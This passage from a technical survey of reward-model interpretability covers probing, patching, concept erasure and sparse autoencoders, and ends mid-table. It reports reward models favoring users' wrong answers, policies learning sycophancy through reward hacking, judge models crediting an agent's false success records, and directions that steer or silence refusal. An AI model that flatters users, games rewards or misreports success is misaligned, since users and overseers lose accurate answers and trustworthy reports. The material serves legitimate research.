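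An ordinary probe can produce the same error. In the earlier example with w = (1, 0) and Δ = (0, 1), the optimal probe pointed along (−0.8, 1). Patching along that direction from true answers into false ones lowers the reward by 0.49 on average, which wrongly suggests that the model penalizes truth. Replacing the whole final state, or patching along Δ, gives the correct average change of zero.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, dispute both the term "illusion" and the tests for it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that the MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component's large effect on the model's preference matters even when it rarely changes the answer, because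 several such components together would change it.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test of dropping the ignored part can reject a good direction. Their example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, with hidden state (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). The third coordinate carries the input to the output, so patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching with only the part of that direction that affects the output raises the output from 1 to just 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase.

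The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patched along the line that this vector spans, which is equivalent to scaling it back to length one, and got an output of 5. But the misleading direction in the same toy network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also gives 5 under that test. When there is a single output, only the component along w affects it, so the test gives the same result for any direction that isn't perpendicular to w. For a reward head, that result is the reward gap between the two answers.

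Replacing the whole state might hide a concept's effect if two parts of the representation inside an MLP both carry the concept but have opposite effects that cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but unlikely as a general explanation, partly because they found directions with even stronger effects after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

### Activations that never occur naturally

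In the two-coordinate example, no input could produce the patched state (0, 1). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a common side effect of interventions. If natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. In tests of three common methods, including DAS and patching along a difference of means, the edited states differed measurably from natural ones.

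An unnatural state can change the output through a part of the network that is otherwise inactive. Grant and colleagues build a small network in which a positive score means class A. The natural states are:

- class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0)
- class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1)

One of its three units adds the first two coordinates, subtracts the last two, and outputs zero if the result is negative. This unit outputs zero for all four natural states, and other units give class A its positive score.

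The mean of class A minus the mean of class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first state in class B gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the previously inactive unit now outputs 0.5. The network switches its answer to A, as the researcher hoped, but the entire score comes from a unit that isn't used to recognize natural members of A.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest point among the class A states and their weighted averages. Here that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class A states. It scores zero, so the effect disappears, which confirms that the original result depended on an unnatural state. But the check can also hide a real effect, because an average of natural states may itself be unnatural. The network doesn't classify this average as A.

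A change that goes unnoticed in one context can also affect the output in another. In an extended version of the toy network, the same edit produces class A in some contexts and a third class in others. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in many contexts and reporting how far it moves states from the natural distribution.

An unnatural state is harmless if the edit that produced it moved the state only in directions that all later computation ignores, because such an edit can't change the output. In a reward model, edits along directions the head ignores meet this condition only after the final normalization, because earlier edits can change the number that the normalization divides by.

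Nadaf's library for reward models includes a check based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an edited state lies from the average natural state, relative to how much natural states vary in that direction. The check flags distant states and treats them as harmless if the edit had little effect and as suspect if it had a large one. A suspect result may still be right, because a concept the model really uses should also produce a large effect. The researcher should therefore try to reproduce the effect with a more natural edit, such as a whole-state patch from a matched answer or a steering vector no longer than the gap between the class means.

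Researchers can also favor natural states when they search for a direction. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched state toward the average of natural states with the intended concept values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty made the edited states more natural without reducing the patches' accuracy. They caution that the penalty lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it.

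### Directions that detect and steer but do not silence

A probe direction can detect and steer a behavior but fail to silence it. The direction *detects* the behavior if it separates examples with the behavior from examples without it. It *steers* the behavior if adding it to the hidden state changes how often the behavior occurs. It *silences* the behavior if projecting it out of the hidden state makes the behavior less common.

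In 2026 an independent researcher posted a comparison of all three tests on a web forum. The behaviors were refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the directions came from differences of means and from logistic regression. Steering worked in every case, with larger pushes producing larger changes. Most directions also detected the behavior well, with an AUROC of at least 0.91 on held-out data. The silencing results were mixed:

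| Model and behavior | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | silences | silences |
| Gemma-2, refusal | refusals rise by 3 points | silences |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | silences | no effect |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | does not silence | fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

The Mistral difference of means had an AUROC of only 0.49, so it didn't detect refusal either. The clearest mismatches are therefore the difference of means for refusal in Gemma-2 and logistic regression for sycophancy in Llama-3. The experiments are small, covering two behaviors and, by the researcher's count, four model families, although the results table lists only three.

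The researcher attributes the failures of the difference of means to confounds, such as formality or sentence length, that differ between the two classes. Suppose, for example, that a hidden state has a coordinate c that controls refusal and a coordinate f for formality, which has no effect on refusal. In the data used to find the direction, refused prompts are at (c, f) = (1, 3) and the others are at (−1, −3). The difference of means then points along (1, 3)/√10.

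This direction separates the two groups perfectly. Adding α times the direction raises c by about 0.32α, so a large enough α also changes refusal. But projecting the direction out replaces c with 0.9c − 0.3f. For a new prompt with c = 1 and neutral formality (f = 0), c falls only to 0.9, so nearly all of the refusal signal remains. For a slightly informal prompt with c = 1 and f = −1, c rises to 1.2 and refusal becomes more likely, as happened with Gemma-2.

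However, on prompts like those in the original data, 0.9c − 0.3f is zero and silencing works. So in a case like this, the confound explains the failure only if formality and refusal are related differently in the test prompts than in the original data. Silencing could also fail because later layers use the hidden state nonlinearly.

The researcher checked for a confound by removing the direction in which states varied most within each class and recomputing the difference of means. In Gemma-2, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.54 with the old one. Projecting out the new direction cut refusals by 17 percentage points, whereas projecting out the old one raised them by 3. The cosine was 0.12 in Mistral and at least 0.92 for refusal in Llama-3.

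For sycophancy in Llama-3, the cosine was 1.00, so there was no sign of a confound in the difference of means. Yet projecting out the logistic regression direction did not suppress the behavior, probably because removing a good detector can leave the class means separated, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

The researcher based a rule on the cosine. If the cosine is at least 0.80, the rule uses the original difference of means; otherwise, it uses the recomputed one. It then tests whether projecting out that direction reduces the behavior by more than chance would explain. Across 22 combinations of model, behavior and checkpoint, the rule found all 17 directions that could suppress a behavior and flagged the other 5 combinations. But the researcher chose the threshold using the same 22 combinations, so this result isn't evidence that the rule would work on other models or concepts.

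The most direct check is to run the silencing test on prompts where likely confounds, such as length and formality, don't differ between the classes. If the behavior persists, the direction may be wrong, or later layers may have rebuilt what the projection removed.

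## What interventions on reward models have found

Researchers developed most of these tests on ordinary language models, and only a few have applied them to reward models. Fein and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments, erasing concept directions just before the reward head, where no later layer can rebuild them. They tested five reward models. Three are from Skywork's V2 series, the successor to the Skywork model discussed so far, and are built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the fifth is the older DeBERTa model.

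Projecting out a difference of means always removes the average reward gap on the examples used to compute it. Results are therefore informative only if they come from new examples or show what else the erasure changed.

### Length and hedging

To find a length direction, Fein and colleagues compared short correct solutions to arithmetic problems with wordier rewrites of the same solutions. The short ones averaged 171 words and the rewrites 477. They checked how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one of about 184 words. A model with no length bias would do equally well with the short and long correct solutions. The table gives these rates in percent, along with the AUROC of a logistic regression that classifies solutions as long or short.

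| Model | AUROC for length | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long solution wins after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.996 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.999 | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 1.000 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 1.000 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |

Erasing length cut the DeBERTa model's accuracy on long correct solutions to about chance, so its earlier accuracy had come from rewarding length. The other four models penalized length, probably because their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers. In three of those four, erasing length closed most of the gap between short and long solutions.

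How well a probe could read length did not reliably predict how much the score depended on it. Probes read length least well in DeBERTa, where erasing it had the largest effect, and almost perfectly in Skywork's Llama model, where erasing it changed accuracy by only 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

The direction came only from arithmetic, but it also worked on the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067 in DeBERTa, but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 in AllenAI's model and rose slightly in the Skywork models. The increases make sense if those models penalized wordiness, since removing a penalty raises the rewards of long responses. The remaining correlation isn't necessarily a bias, because the better responses may also be longer.

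Fein and colleagues also tried the erasure in best-of-n sampling, with 64 solutions to each arithmetic problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

For hedging, the two answers in each pair were identical except that one began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding those words to a correct answer lowered its chance of outscoring an incorrect one by 22.6 points on average. After the erasure, the penalty ranged from −3.6 to 1.8 points across models. Because only the hedge differed within each pair, this is some of the cleanest evidence that reward models use a particular concept.

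Fein and colleagues also compared direct and hedged versions of the correct answer on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Before the erasure, Skywork's Llama model scored the direct version higher 99.7% of the time on questions where it had ranked the correct answer first, and 98.6% of the time on questions where it hadn't. After the erasure, those figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the score now favored hedging mainly where the model had got the question wrong. The hedging penalty had been so large that this difference almost never affected which version scored higher.

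### The same erasure can help one model and harm another

In another experiment, Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each correct answer and recorded which version earned the highest reward. In a well-calibrated model, the high-confidence version should win mainly on questions the model ranks correctly. They then erased the directions for the three levels at different strengths α. The table shows, for each strength, the rank correlation between the winning confidence level and whether the model ranked the question correctly.

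| Model | No erasure | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full erasure doubled calibration in Skywork's Qwen 8B model but cut it by more than half in both Llama models. If "confidence: high" adds the same 3 points to every answer, the high-confidence version always wins, whether or not the answer is correct. Removing the 3 points makes the result depend on smaller, more informative differences. That may be roughly what happened in the Qwen model. In the Llama models, the bonus was probably larger on questions they ranked correctly, so erasing it also removed useful information. Setting α to 1.5 goes past full erasure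 and leaves half of the original component with its sign reversed.

Erasing the correct answer's position in a list of options also gave mixed results. Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer among positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across positions. In DeBERTa, erasing position cut the standard deviation on arithmetic questions from 27.7 points to 4.3. In Skywork's smallest model, a probe detected position better than in DeBERTa (AUROC 0.889 versus 0.653), but the erasure lowered the standard deviation by at most 1.2 points on any of four datasets. That model's accuracy on arithmetic still varied by 16 points, so its score depended on position in some way that the erased directions did not capture.

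None of these erasures lowered overall accuracy much. On RewardBench 2, the five models averaged 70.1% before erasure and between 69.3% and 70.1% afterwards. That average includes DeBERTa, which could hardly fall because it started at 26.4%, about the level of guessing, but no other model fell by more than 1.9 points. The size of the rewards changed far more than their order. In Skywork's Qwen 8B model, erasing length, position and hedging together roughly halved the average gap between better and worse responses, from 10.68 to 5.52. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order, but reinforcement learning also uses the size, so a developer might have to rescale the rewards or lower the KL penalty.

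### Sycophancy, where agreement outweighs truth

This treatment worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a user's opinion to each question ("I think the answer is ...") and checked whether the model gave the user's answer the highest score. Ideally, it would do so 0% of the time for wrong suggestions and 100% of the time for right ones.

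| Model | Favors the user's wrong answer | Favors the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-V2 Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a policy trained against such a score can learn to agree with users whether or not they are right. But a reward model doesn't have to ignore truth to prefer a wrong answer that matches the user's opinion. Suppose a correct answer gets 2 extra points and an answer that matches the user's opinion gets 3. With no opinion in the prompt, the correct answer wins by 2. If the user suggests a wrong answer, that answer wins by 1, even though the correct answer still gets its 2 points.

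If the reward head ignored truth, right and wrong suggestions should be about equally persuasive. Their persuasiveness differed greatly in the four newer models, so some form of overriding is the better explanation there. DeBERTa fits the pattern of ignoring, with rates of 60.2% and 63.3%. Choosing questions that a model got right also selects its lucky guesses, which will be common for a weak model.

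Fein and colleagues then erased the difference of means between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't. They measured how often the model favored a wrong suggestion and, on separate questions it had got wrong without help, how often a right suggestion corrected it. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the erasure cut Skywork's Qwen 8B model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but also cut its use of right ones from 57.0% to 16.8%. On arithmetic, AllenAI's model got worse on both measures. Its acceptance of wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and its use of right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the erasure never reduced harmful agreement without also reducing helpful agreement.

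Fein and colleagues call this bias complex and say that agreement is collinear with useful signals. The direction that raises the reward for undeserved agreement also raises it for deserved agreement, so a single projection removes both effects. This *entanglement* is a different problem from an ignored concept. If the head ignored truth, a developer could try adding weight along the truth direction. Here the head already responds to the relevant direction, and changing that response affects both good and bad answers.

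An appendix to the paper tests this explanation with one round of INLP on each model's final hidden states. For hedging, the first probe reached an AUROC between 0.812 and 1.000, and a fresh probe after the projection reached only 0.516 to 0.561. One direction therefore held nearly all the linearly readable information about hedging. The first probe for separating agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones reached only 0.491 to 0.771, and in DeBERTa it did no better than chance.

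The low scores are consistent with the two kinds of agreement being hard to separate linearly, but they probably understate how well the reward head can separate them. AllenAI's model scored 0.606 on this test, yet it favored right suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58.3% of the time. The probe classifies single answers drawn from many questions, while the reward model compares answers to the same question, so anything the question contributes equally to all of them cancels out.

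Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlate weakly with how closely a response matches the writing style of particular language models. They class this bias as too complex for one direction. But in the same appendix, removing one direction cut the AUROC for style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as it did for hedging. A single projection might therefore work better on style than they expected.

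### Steering that repeats the geometry

Nadaf studied two other reward models, the original Skywork model and ArmoRM. For each of six concepts, he computed a difference-of-means direction from pairs of responses and measured its cosine with the reward head's weights. He then added multiples of the direction, from −2 to 2, to the last token's hidden state and measured the slope, which is the change in reward per unit of steering.

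| Concept | Skywork: cosine | Skywork: slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM: cosine | ArmoRM: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

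In Skywork, the slope divided by the cosine is nearly the same for all six concepts. The library steers at the final layer by default, and adding αv there changes the reward by α(w · v), apart from normalization. If v has length one, w · v is the length of w times the cosine, so the slopes must be proportional to the cosines and the plots of reward against α must be close to straight lines. Nadaf, however, presents the slopes as causal evidence and takes the straight lines as a strong sign that the model represents each concept as a direction.

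Any other direction with a cosine of 0.34 should also give a slope of about 1, whether or not it represents agreement. So steering confirmed that the head is linear but added almost nothing to what the cosines already showed about the concepts. Steering in the middle of the network could have been more informative, because the later layers might have amplified or cancelled the change.

The cosines of 0.25 to 0.34 are far from chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. It is less clear which concepts they reflect. Confidence and hedging should be close to opposites, yet both have a positive cosine with Skywork's head, probably because the positive examples of both concepts share some other quality that the head rewards. Nadaf's separate behavioral tests also suggest that the cosines reflect something other than the named concepts, since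 Skywork gave *lower* rewards to longer, more confident and more flattering versions of a response. Those tests used only two or three pairs each, so they are weak evidence too.

ArmoRM's cosines never exceed 0.08 in absolute value, but they compare each concept with the average of the model's 19 weight vectors, so they don't rule out a strong effect on some prompts.

The slopes look about a hundred times smaller in ArmoRM mainly because its rewards are on a smaller scale. The average gap between better and worse responses on helpfulness was 6.4 points in Skywork and 0.08 in ArmoRM. One unit of steering along the helpfulness direction therefore moves the reward by about 13% of the average gap in Skywork and 10% in ArmoRM.

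### Attribution and patching

Nadaf's main finding is that a component's direct contribution to the reward does not predict the effect of patching it. He ranked the 64 attention steps and MLPs in each model by both measures. The rank correlation averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

Each average covers three correlations, for helpfulness, correctness and safety, and each correlation comes from a single pair of responses. They were −0.445, −0.255 and −0.067 in Skywork, and −0.282, 0.125 and 0.075 in ArmoRM. Three of the six are statistically significant, but only if a network's 64 components count as independent observations. They aren't independent, since neighboring layers behave alike. Another pair of responses might also give quite different correlations. Nadaf acknowledges that each result is for a specific example.

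The patches also have a problem. In the helpfulness pair discussed earlier, patching Skywork's last MLP had almost no effect despite its large direct contribution. Nadaf attributes results like this to parallel paths that compensate for the change, but only normalization and the head come after the last MLP, so no later layer can compensate. Swapping its output at the last token should therefore change the reward by roughly its direct contribution, unless rescaling happened to cancel the change.

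The result may also come from how the library handles responses of different lengths. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter sequence. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps its own activations, so patching the last MLP can't affect the reward. If it is shorter, its last token receives an activation from partway through the other response. Either way, the patch doesn't test what the last MLP contributed to the gap.

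Patches to early layers have the opposite problem. The first MLP processes little more than the individual words, so swapping its output at every shared position replaces much of the input with words from another response, often in the wrong places. This lowered the reward by 30.31 points in the same helpfulness pair. Replacing one response with the other would change the reward only by the gap between them, which averaged 6.4 points on helpfulness pairs. The much larger drop suggests that the patch produced a hidden state unlike that of either response.

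Direct contributions can still be misleading, but these correlations are weak evidence of how often that happens in reward models. A better test would use many pairs of equal length that differ in a word or two.

### Learned features and shared neurons

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Many of the features turn out to have a recognizable meaning. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM whose head works directly on such features. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the layers above it, and trained a linear head on the features:

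r = Σ zᵢwᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight in the head. With a hidden state of 4,096 coordinates, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. A researcher can therefore list which features contributed to any reward. One feature, active on text about hacking and credit card theft, has a weight of −0.000877, and another, active on calculations and programming, has a weight of +0.000801.

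Zhang and colleagues picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Rewards for good responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while other rewards hardly changed. Multiplying wᵢ by c always changes the reward by (c − 1)zᵢwᵢ, where zᵢ is the feature's activation, so the experiment tested when the feature is active. It shows that the feature is fairly specific to safe responses.

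This design did not make the model less accurate. The largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the original Skywork model. The design also makes ignored concepts easy to look for, because they would be features that are active on, say, false answers but have weights near zero. The features Zhang and colleagues describe all raise or lower the reward. Since training adjusts the lower layers to suit the sparse features, the features SARM ignores might not match what an ordinary reward head ignores.

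In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder three quarters of the way through ordinary reward models based on Llama 3.2. They looked for features whose activity differed most between preferred and rejected responses in safety data, and kept 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. They then used these features to select 5% of the training pairs, reversed the labels on those pairs, and trained a new 1-billion-parameter model. The safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while the score on ordinary chat stayed near 90. Reversing the labels on the same number of random pairs left the safety score at 92.8.

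So the features are good for identifying the examples that teach a reward model about safety. But Shi and colleagues changed the training data, not the features inside a trained model, so the experiment doesn't show that the original head used them. Their top feature also gives reason for caution. GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harm, yet it was more active in the preferred responses, possibly because those responses name the harm they refuse to assist with.

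Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, intervened on individual neurons. They trained 54 small reward models, based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, to score responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They selected the neurons in each model with the highest average activation on the relevant data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets from the same layers.

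Zeroing the shared neurons in the models trained on both goals lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons unique to either goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. However, an overlap of 50% means the shared set was about twice as large as either unique set. Neurons that are highly active on both kinds of data may also be highly active on everything, in which case zeroing them would hurt performance in general.

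Other results in the paper also look like general damage. In models trained only on harmlessness, switching off the selected neurons cut accuracy from 98.7% to 71.2% on prompts the model should refuse, and raised it from 5.8% to 32.8% on prompts it should answer. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons support harmlessness and suppress helpfulness. But pushing every score toward zero would also move both accuracies toward 50%. They found that the scores became more concentrated around zero.

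In a more specific patching experiment, they copied the shared neurons' activations from a helpfulness-only model into a model trained on both goals, did the same with a harmlessness-only model, and checked whether the two patches moved accuracy in the same direction. A score of 1 means the patches always agreed, and −1 means they always disagreed. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons scored −0.5 and random neurons scored 0.375. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were −0.039 and 0.088, so the conflict was clear only on harmlessness tasks. This is another sign of entanglement, in which the same neurons carry information that pulls the reward in different directions.

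### Evidence of a concept that is readable and ignored

There is almost no direct evidence of a reward model whose hidden state encodes a concept such as truth while its head ignores it. That would take both a probe that detects the concept in held-out answers and an intervention on the concept that leaves the rewards unchanged, and none of these studies reports both for truth. Most of them found instead that some concepts affect the score when they shouldn't.

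Length in Skywork's V2 Llama model is the closest example of a concept that a probe finds and the reward head ignores. A probe could read length with an AUROC of 0.999, and erasing it barely changed how often correct solutions won. But some dependence on length remained, and a reward model should ignore length when judging arithmetic anyway. DeBERTa's chance-level accuracy on arithmetic suggests that its reward head ignores truth, but Fein and colleagues did not fit a probe to test whether the model represents truth. ArmoRM's improvement over the model it came from shows that the earlier model left useful information unused, but doesn't identify which concept was involved.

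*Claim Laundering* (2026) makes the most direct comparison between probes and a model's own scores, but it studies models that judge whether an AI agent's last step took effect, not models of human preference. On phone tasks where the agent had recorded success, the models' scores separated real successes from failures with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61. Linear probes on the same models' hidden states reached 0.74 to 0.79 on apps, tasks or goals absent from the probes' training data. A classifier given only the text did much worse, so the probes were probably not just detecting telltale words. The hidden states clearly held information about failure that the scores did not reflect well. The study did not erase or patch that information, so the models may still have used some of it in scoring but given more weight to the agent's false record, much as a reward model can give more weight to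 a user's opinion than to the truth.

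## Why training leaves information that the output does not use

A reward model's hidden states come mostly from pretraining, when the network learned to predict text. Predicting the next word of a forum argument or a court transcript requires information about topic, grammar, tone and the writer's beliefs. Reward training then adjusts the network on a much smaller set of comparisons, so much of that information can remain.

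In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical preference data. They then scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual success and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based model favored words about love and friendship. The gap was widest at the start of training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In their experiments, the two models became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a Qwen-based model still differed from both after that many.

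These inherited preferences changed the reward models' scores, although nobody had put them in the labels. Pretraining therefore explains why the hidden state contains so much information, but which parts of it affect the score depends on the loss.

### What the preference loss leaves open

Suppose the reward is the sum of s(x, y), which depends on the response, and C(x), which depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry probability that the labeler prefers y⁺ is then

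σ( [s(x, y⁺) + C(x)] − [s(x, y⁻) + C(x)] ) = σ( s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) )

and C(x) has cancelled. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a general proposition. The loss can't distinguish a model that adds 5 points to every answer about medicine from one that adds nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, had to deal with this when they combined several reward models. The median of several scores means little if each model has its own C(x), so they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

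Information about the prompt can still matter if it changes how the model scores the response. For example, a reward model might give precision more weight when the question is medical. That effect is part of s(x, y) and doesn't cancel.

The same cancellation happens in the hidden state. Let d = h⁺ − h⁻ be the difference between the two final hidden states, and p the probability that the model gives to the labeler's actual choice. One step of gradient descent on the head adds η(1 − p)d to w, where η is the learning rate. The head's response to a concept direction v, which is w · v, therefore changes by

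η(1 − p)(v · d)

If both responses have the same component along v, then v · d = 0 and the step does not change w · v. Training on a pair of equally true answers therefore does not change the head's weight on truth, however clearly the hidden states encode it.

The head starts with random weights, so w · v usually starts near zero but not at it. If the concept never differs within a pair, w · v stays at its random starting value unless weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces it. The reward may then depend a little on the concept, even though the training data contained no evidence about whether it should.

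The reward head is more likely to end up ignoring a concept that differs within pairs but is unrelated to the labels. Suppose w · v = 0.2, and the two responses differ by 1 along v but are otherwise equal. In half the pairs, the labeler prefers the response with more of the concept. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.55, so the training step raises w · v in proportion to 0.45. In the other half, the labeler prefers the response with less of the concept. The model gives that choice a probability of 0.45, so the step lowers w · v in proportion to 0.55. On average, w · v falls until it reaches zero.

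The best weight for a concept can be zero even when the concept predicts the labels. For example, labelers who can't check facts may pick the answer that sounds confident, and true answers may sound confident more often than false ones. If the hidden state encodes both truth and confidence, the head can predict the labels from confidence alone, and also using truth would not improve its predictions.

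Preference data can leave open how a reward model should score new responses. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times on the same task. At three billion parameters, the 25 reward models for helpfulness averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often. The training comparisons were compatible with many ways of scoring new responses, and the representation inherited from pretraining helped determine which one each model learned.

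### Encoding what a task does not need

The argument about gradients assumes the hidden states are fixed, but reward training also changes the network that computes them. Training could in principle remove any information the head doesn't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether this happens in smaller networks.

Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. One training set contained only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. A second set of the same size had the usual mixture of tenses. After training, the researchers froze each network and fitted a probe to tell past from present in new sentences. They did the same for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for whether the object was. The table gives probe accuracy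 in percent for one of their four architectures, where guessing would score 50.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, property varied | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

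Holding a property constant during training changed the probes' accuracy by less than one point. Starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones lowered accuracy by about 10 to 20 points, so much of what the probes detected came from pretraining. This result is even more relevant to a reward model, which starts with far more pretrained parameters than word vectors alone.

Some irrelevant information survived even without pretraining. In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to check whether two strings began with the same letter, with the letter c inserted at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with fewer units kept less of this information but did the task equally well, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant details partly because they have spare capacity.

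The control on tense was imperfect, because the automatic rules for sorting sentences agreed with existing labels only about 89% of the time. A larger limitation is that the researchers did not intervene on the networks. They showed that a network can encode a property its task doesn't need, but not that its output ignores the property. A network trained only on past-tense sentences might well change its answer when the tense changes, because training never penalized that. A reward head could likewise respond to a concept that its training didn't require, because the value of w · v is accidental.

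### Erased, rerouted or rescaled

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, separated what a model encodes from what it uses by building artificial worlds in which they could calculate which information does not affect the reward. In each world, a hidden process with two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable, produces a stream of symbols. A small transformer learns to predict the stream, and to do this well it must track the probability of every combination of the two variables. These probabilities are called its belief state. A second round of training, called post-training, then rewards the model for naming a symbol from the class that matches the task variable. The nuisance variable does not affect the reward.

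Suppose two histories each imply an 80% chance that the task variable is 1 and a 20% chance that it is 0, but the nuisance variable is certainly 0 under the first history and certainly 1 under the second. Each answer has the same expected reward under both histories. The difference between the two beliefs lies in the *reward-null kernel*, the set of changes in belief that leave every answer's expected reward unchanged. The kernel resembles the null space of a reward head, but it follows from the definition of the reward, so the researchers knew it before training.

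Part of the kernel affects the model's prediction of the next symbol, and they call this part next-token-visible. The rest matters only for later symbols and is next-token-invisible. They took three measurements, each as a ratio to its value before post-training:

- **Representation:** how well a newly fitted linear probe recovers the information.
- **Use:** how much the model's choice changes when the researchers replace its history with one that has the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols.
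- **Share of variance:** how much of the variation in the hidden states the information accounts for.

Li and colleagues call information *erased* if a probe can no longer recover it. They call it *rerouted* if a probe can recover it but the model's choice depends on it less, and *rescaled* if the model still represents and uses it but it accounts for a smaller share of the variance. Both histories in their test of use are natural inputs, so the test avoids the unnatural hidden states that patching and steering can produce.

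| Post-training | Visible part, readable | Invisible part, readable | Use | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
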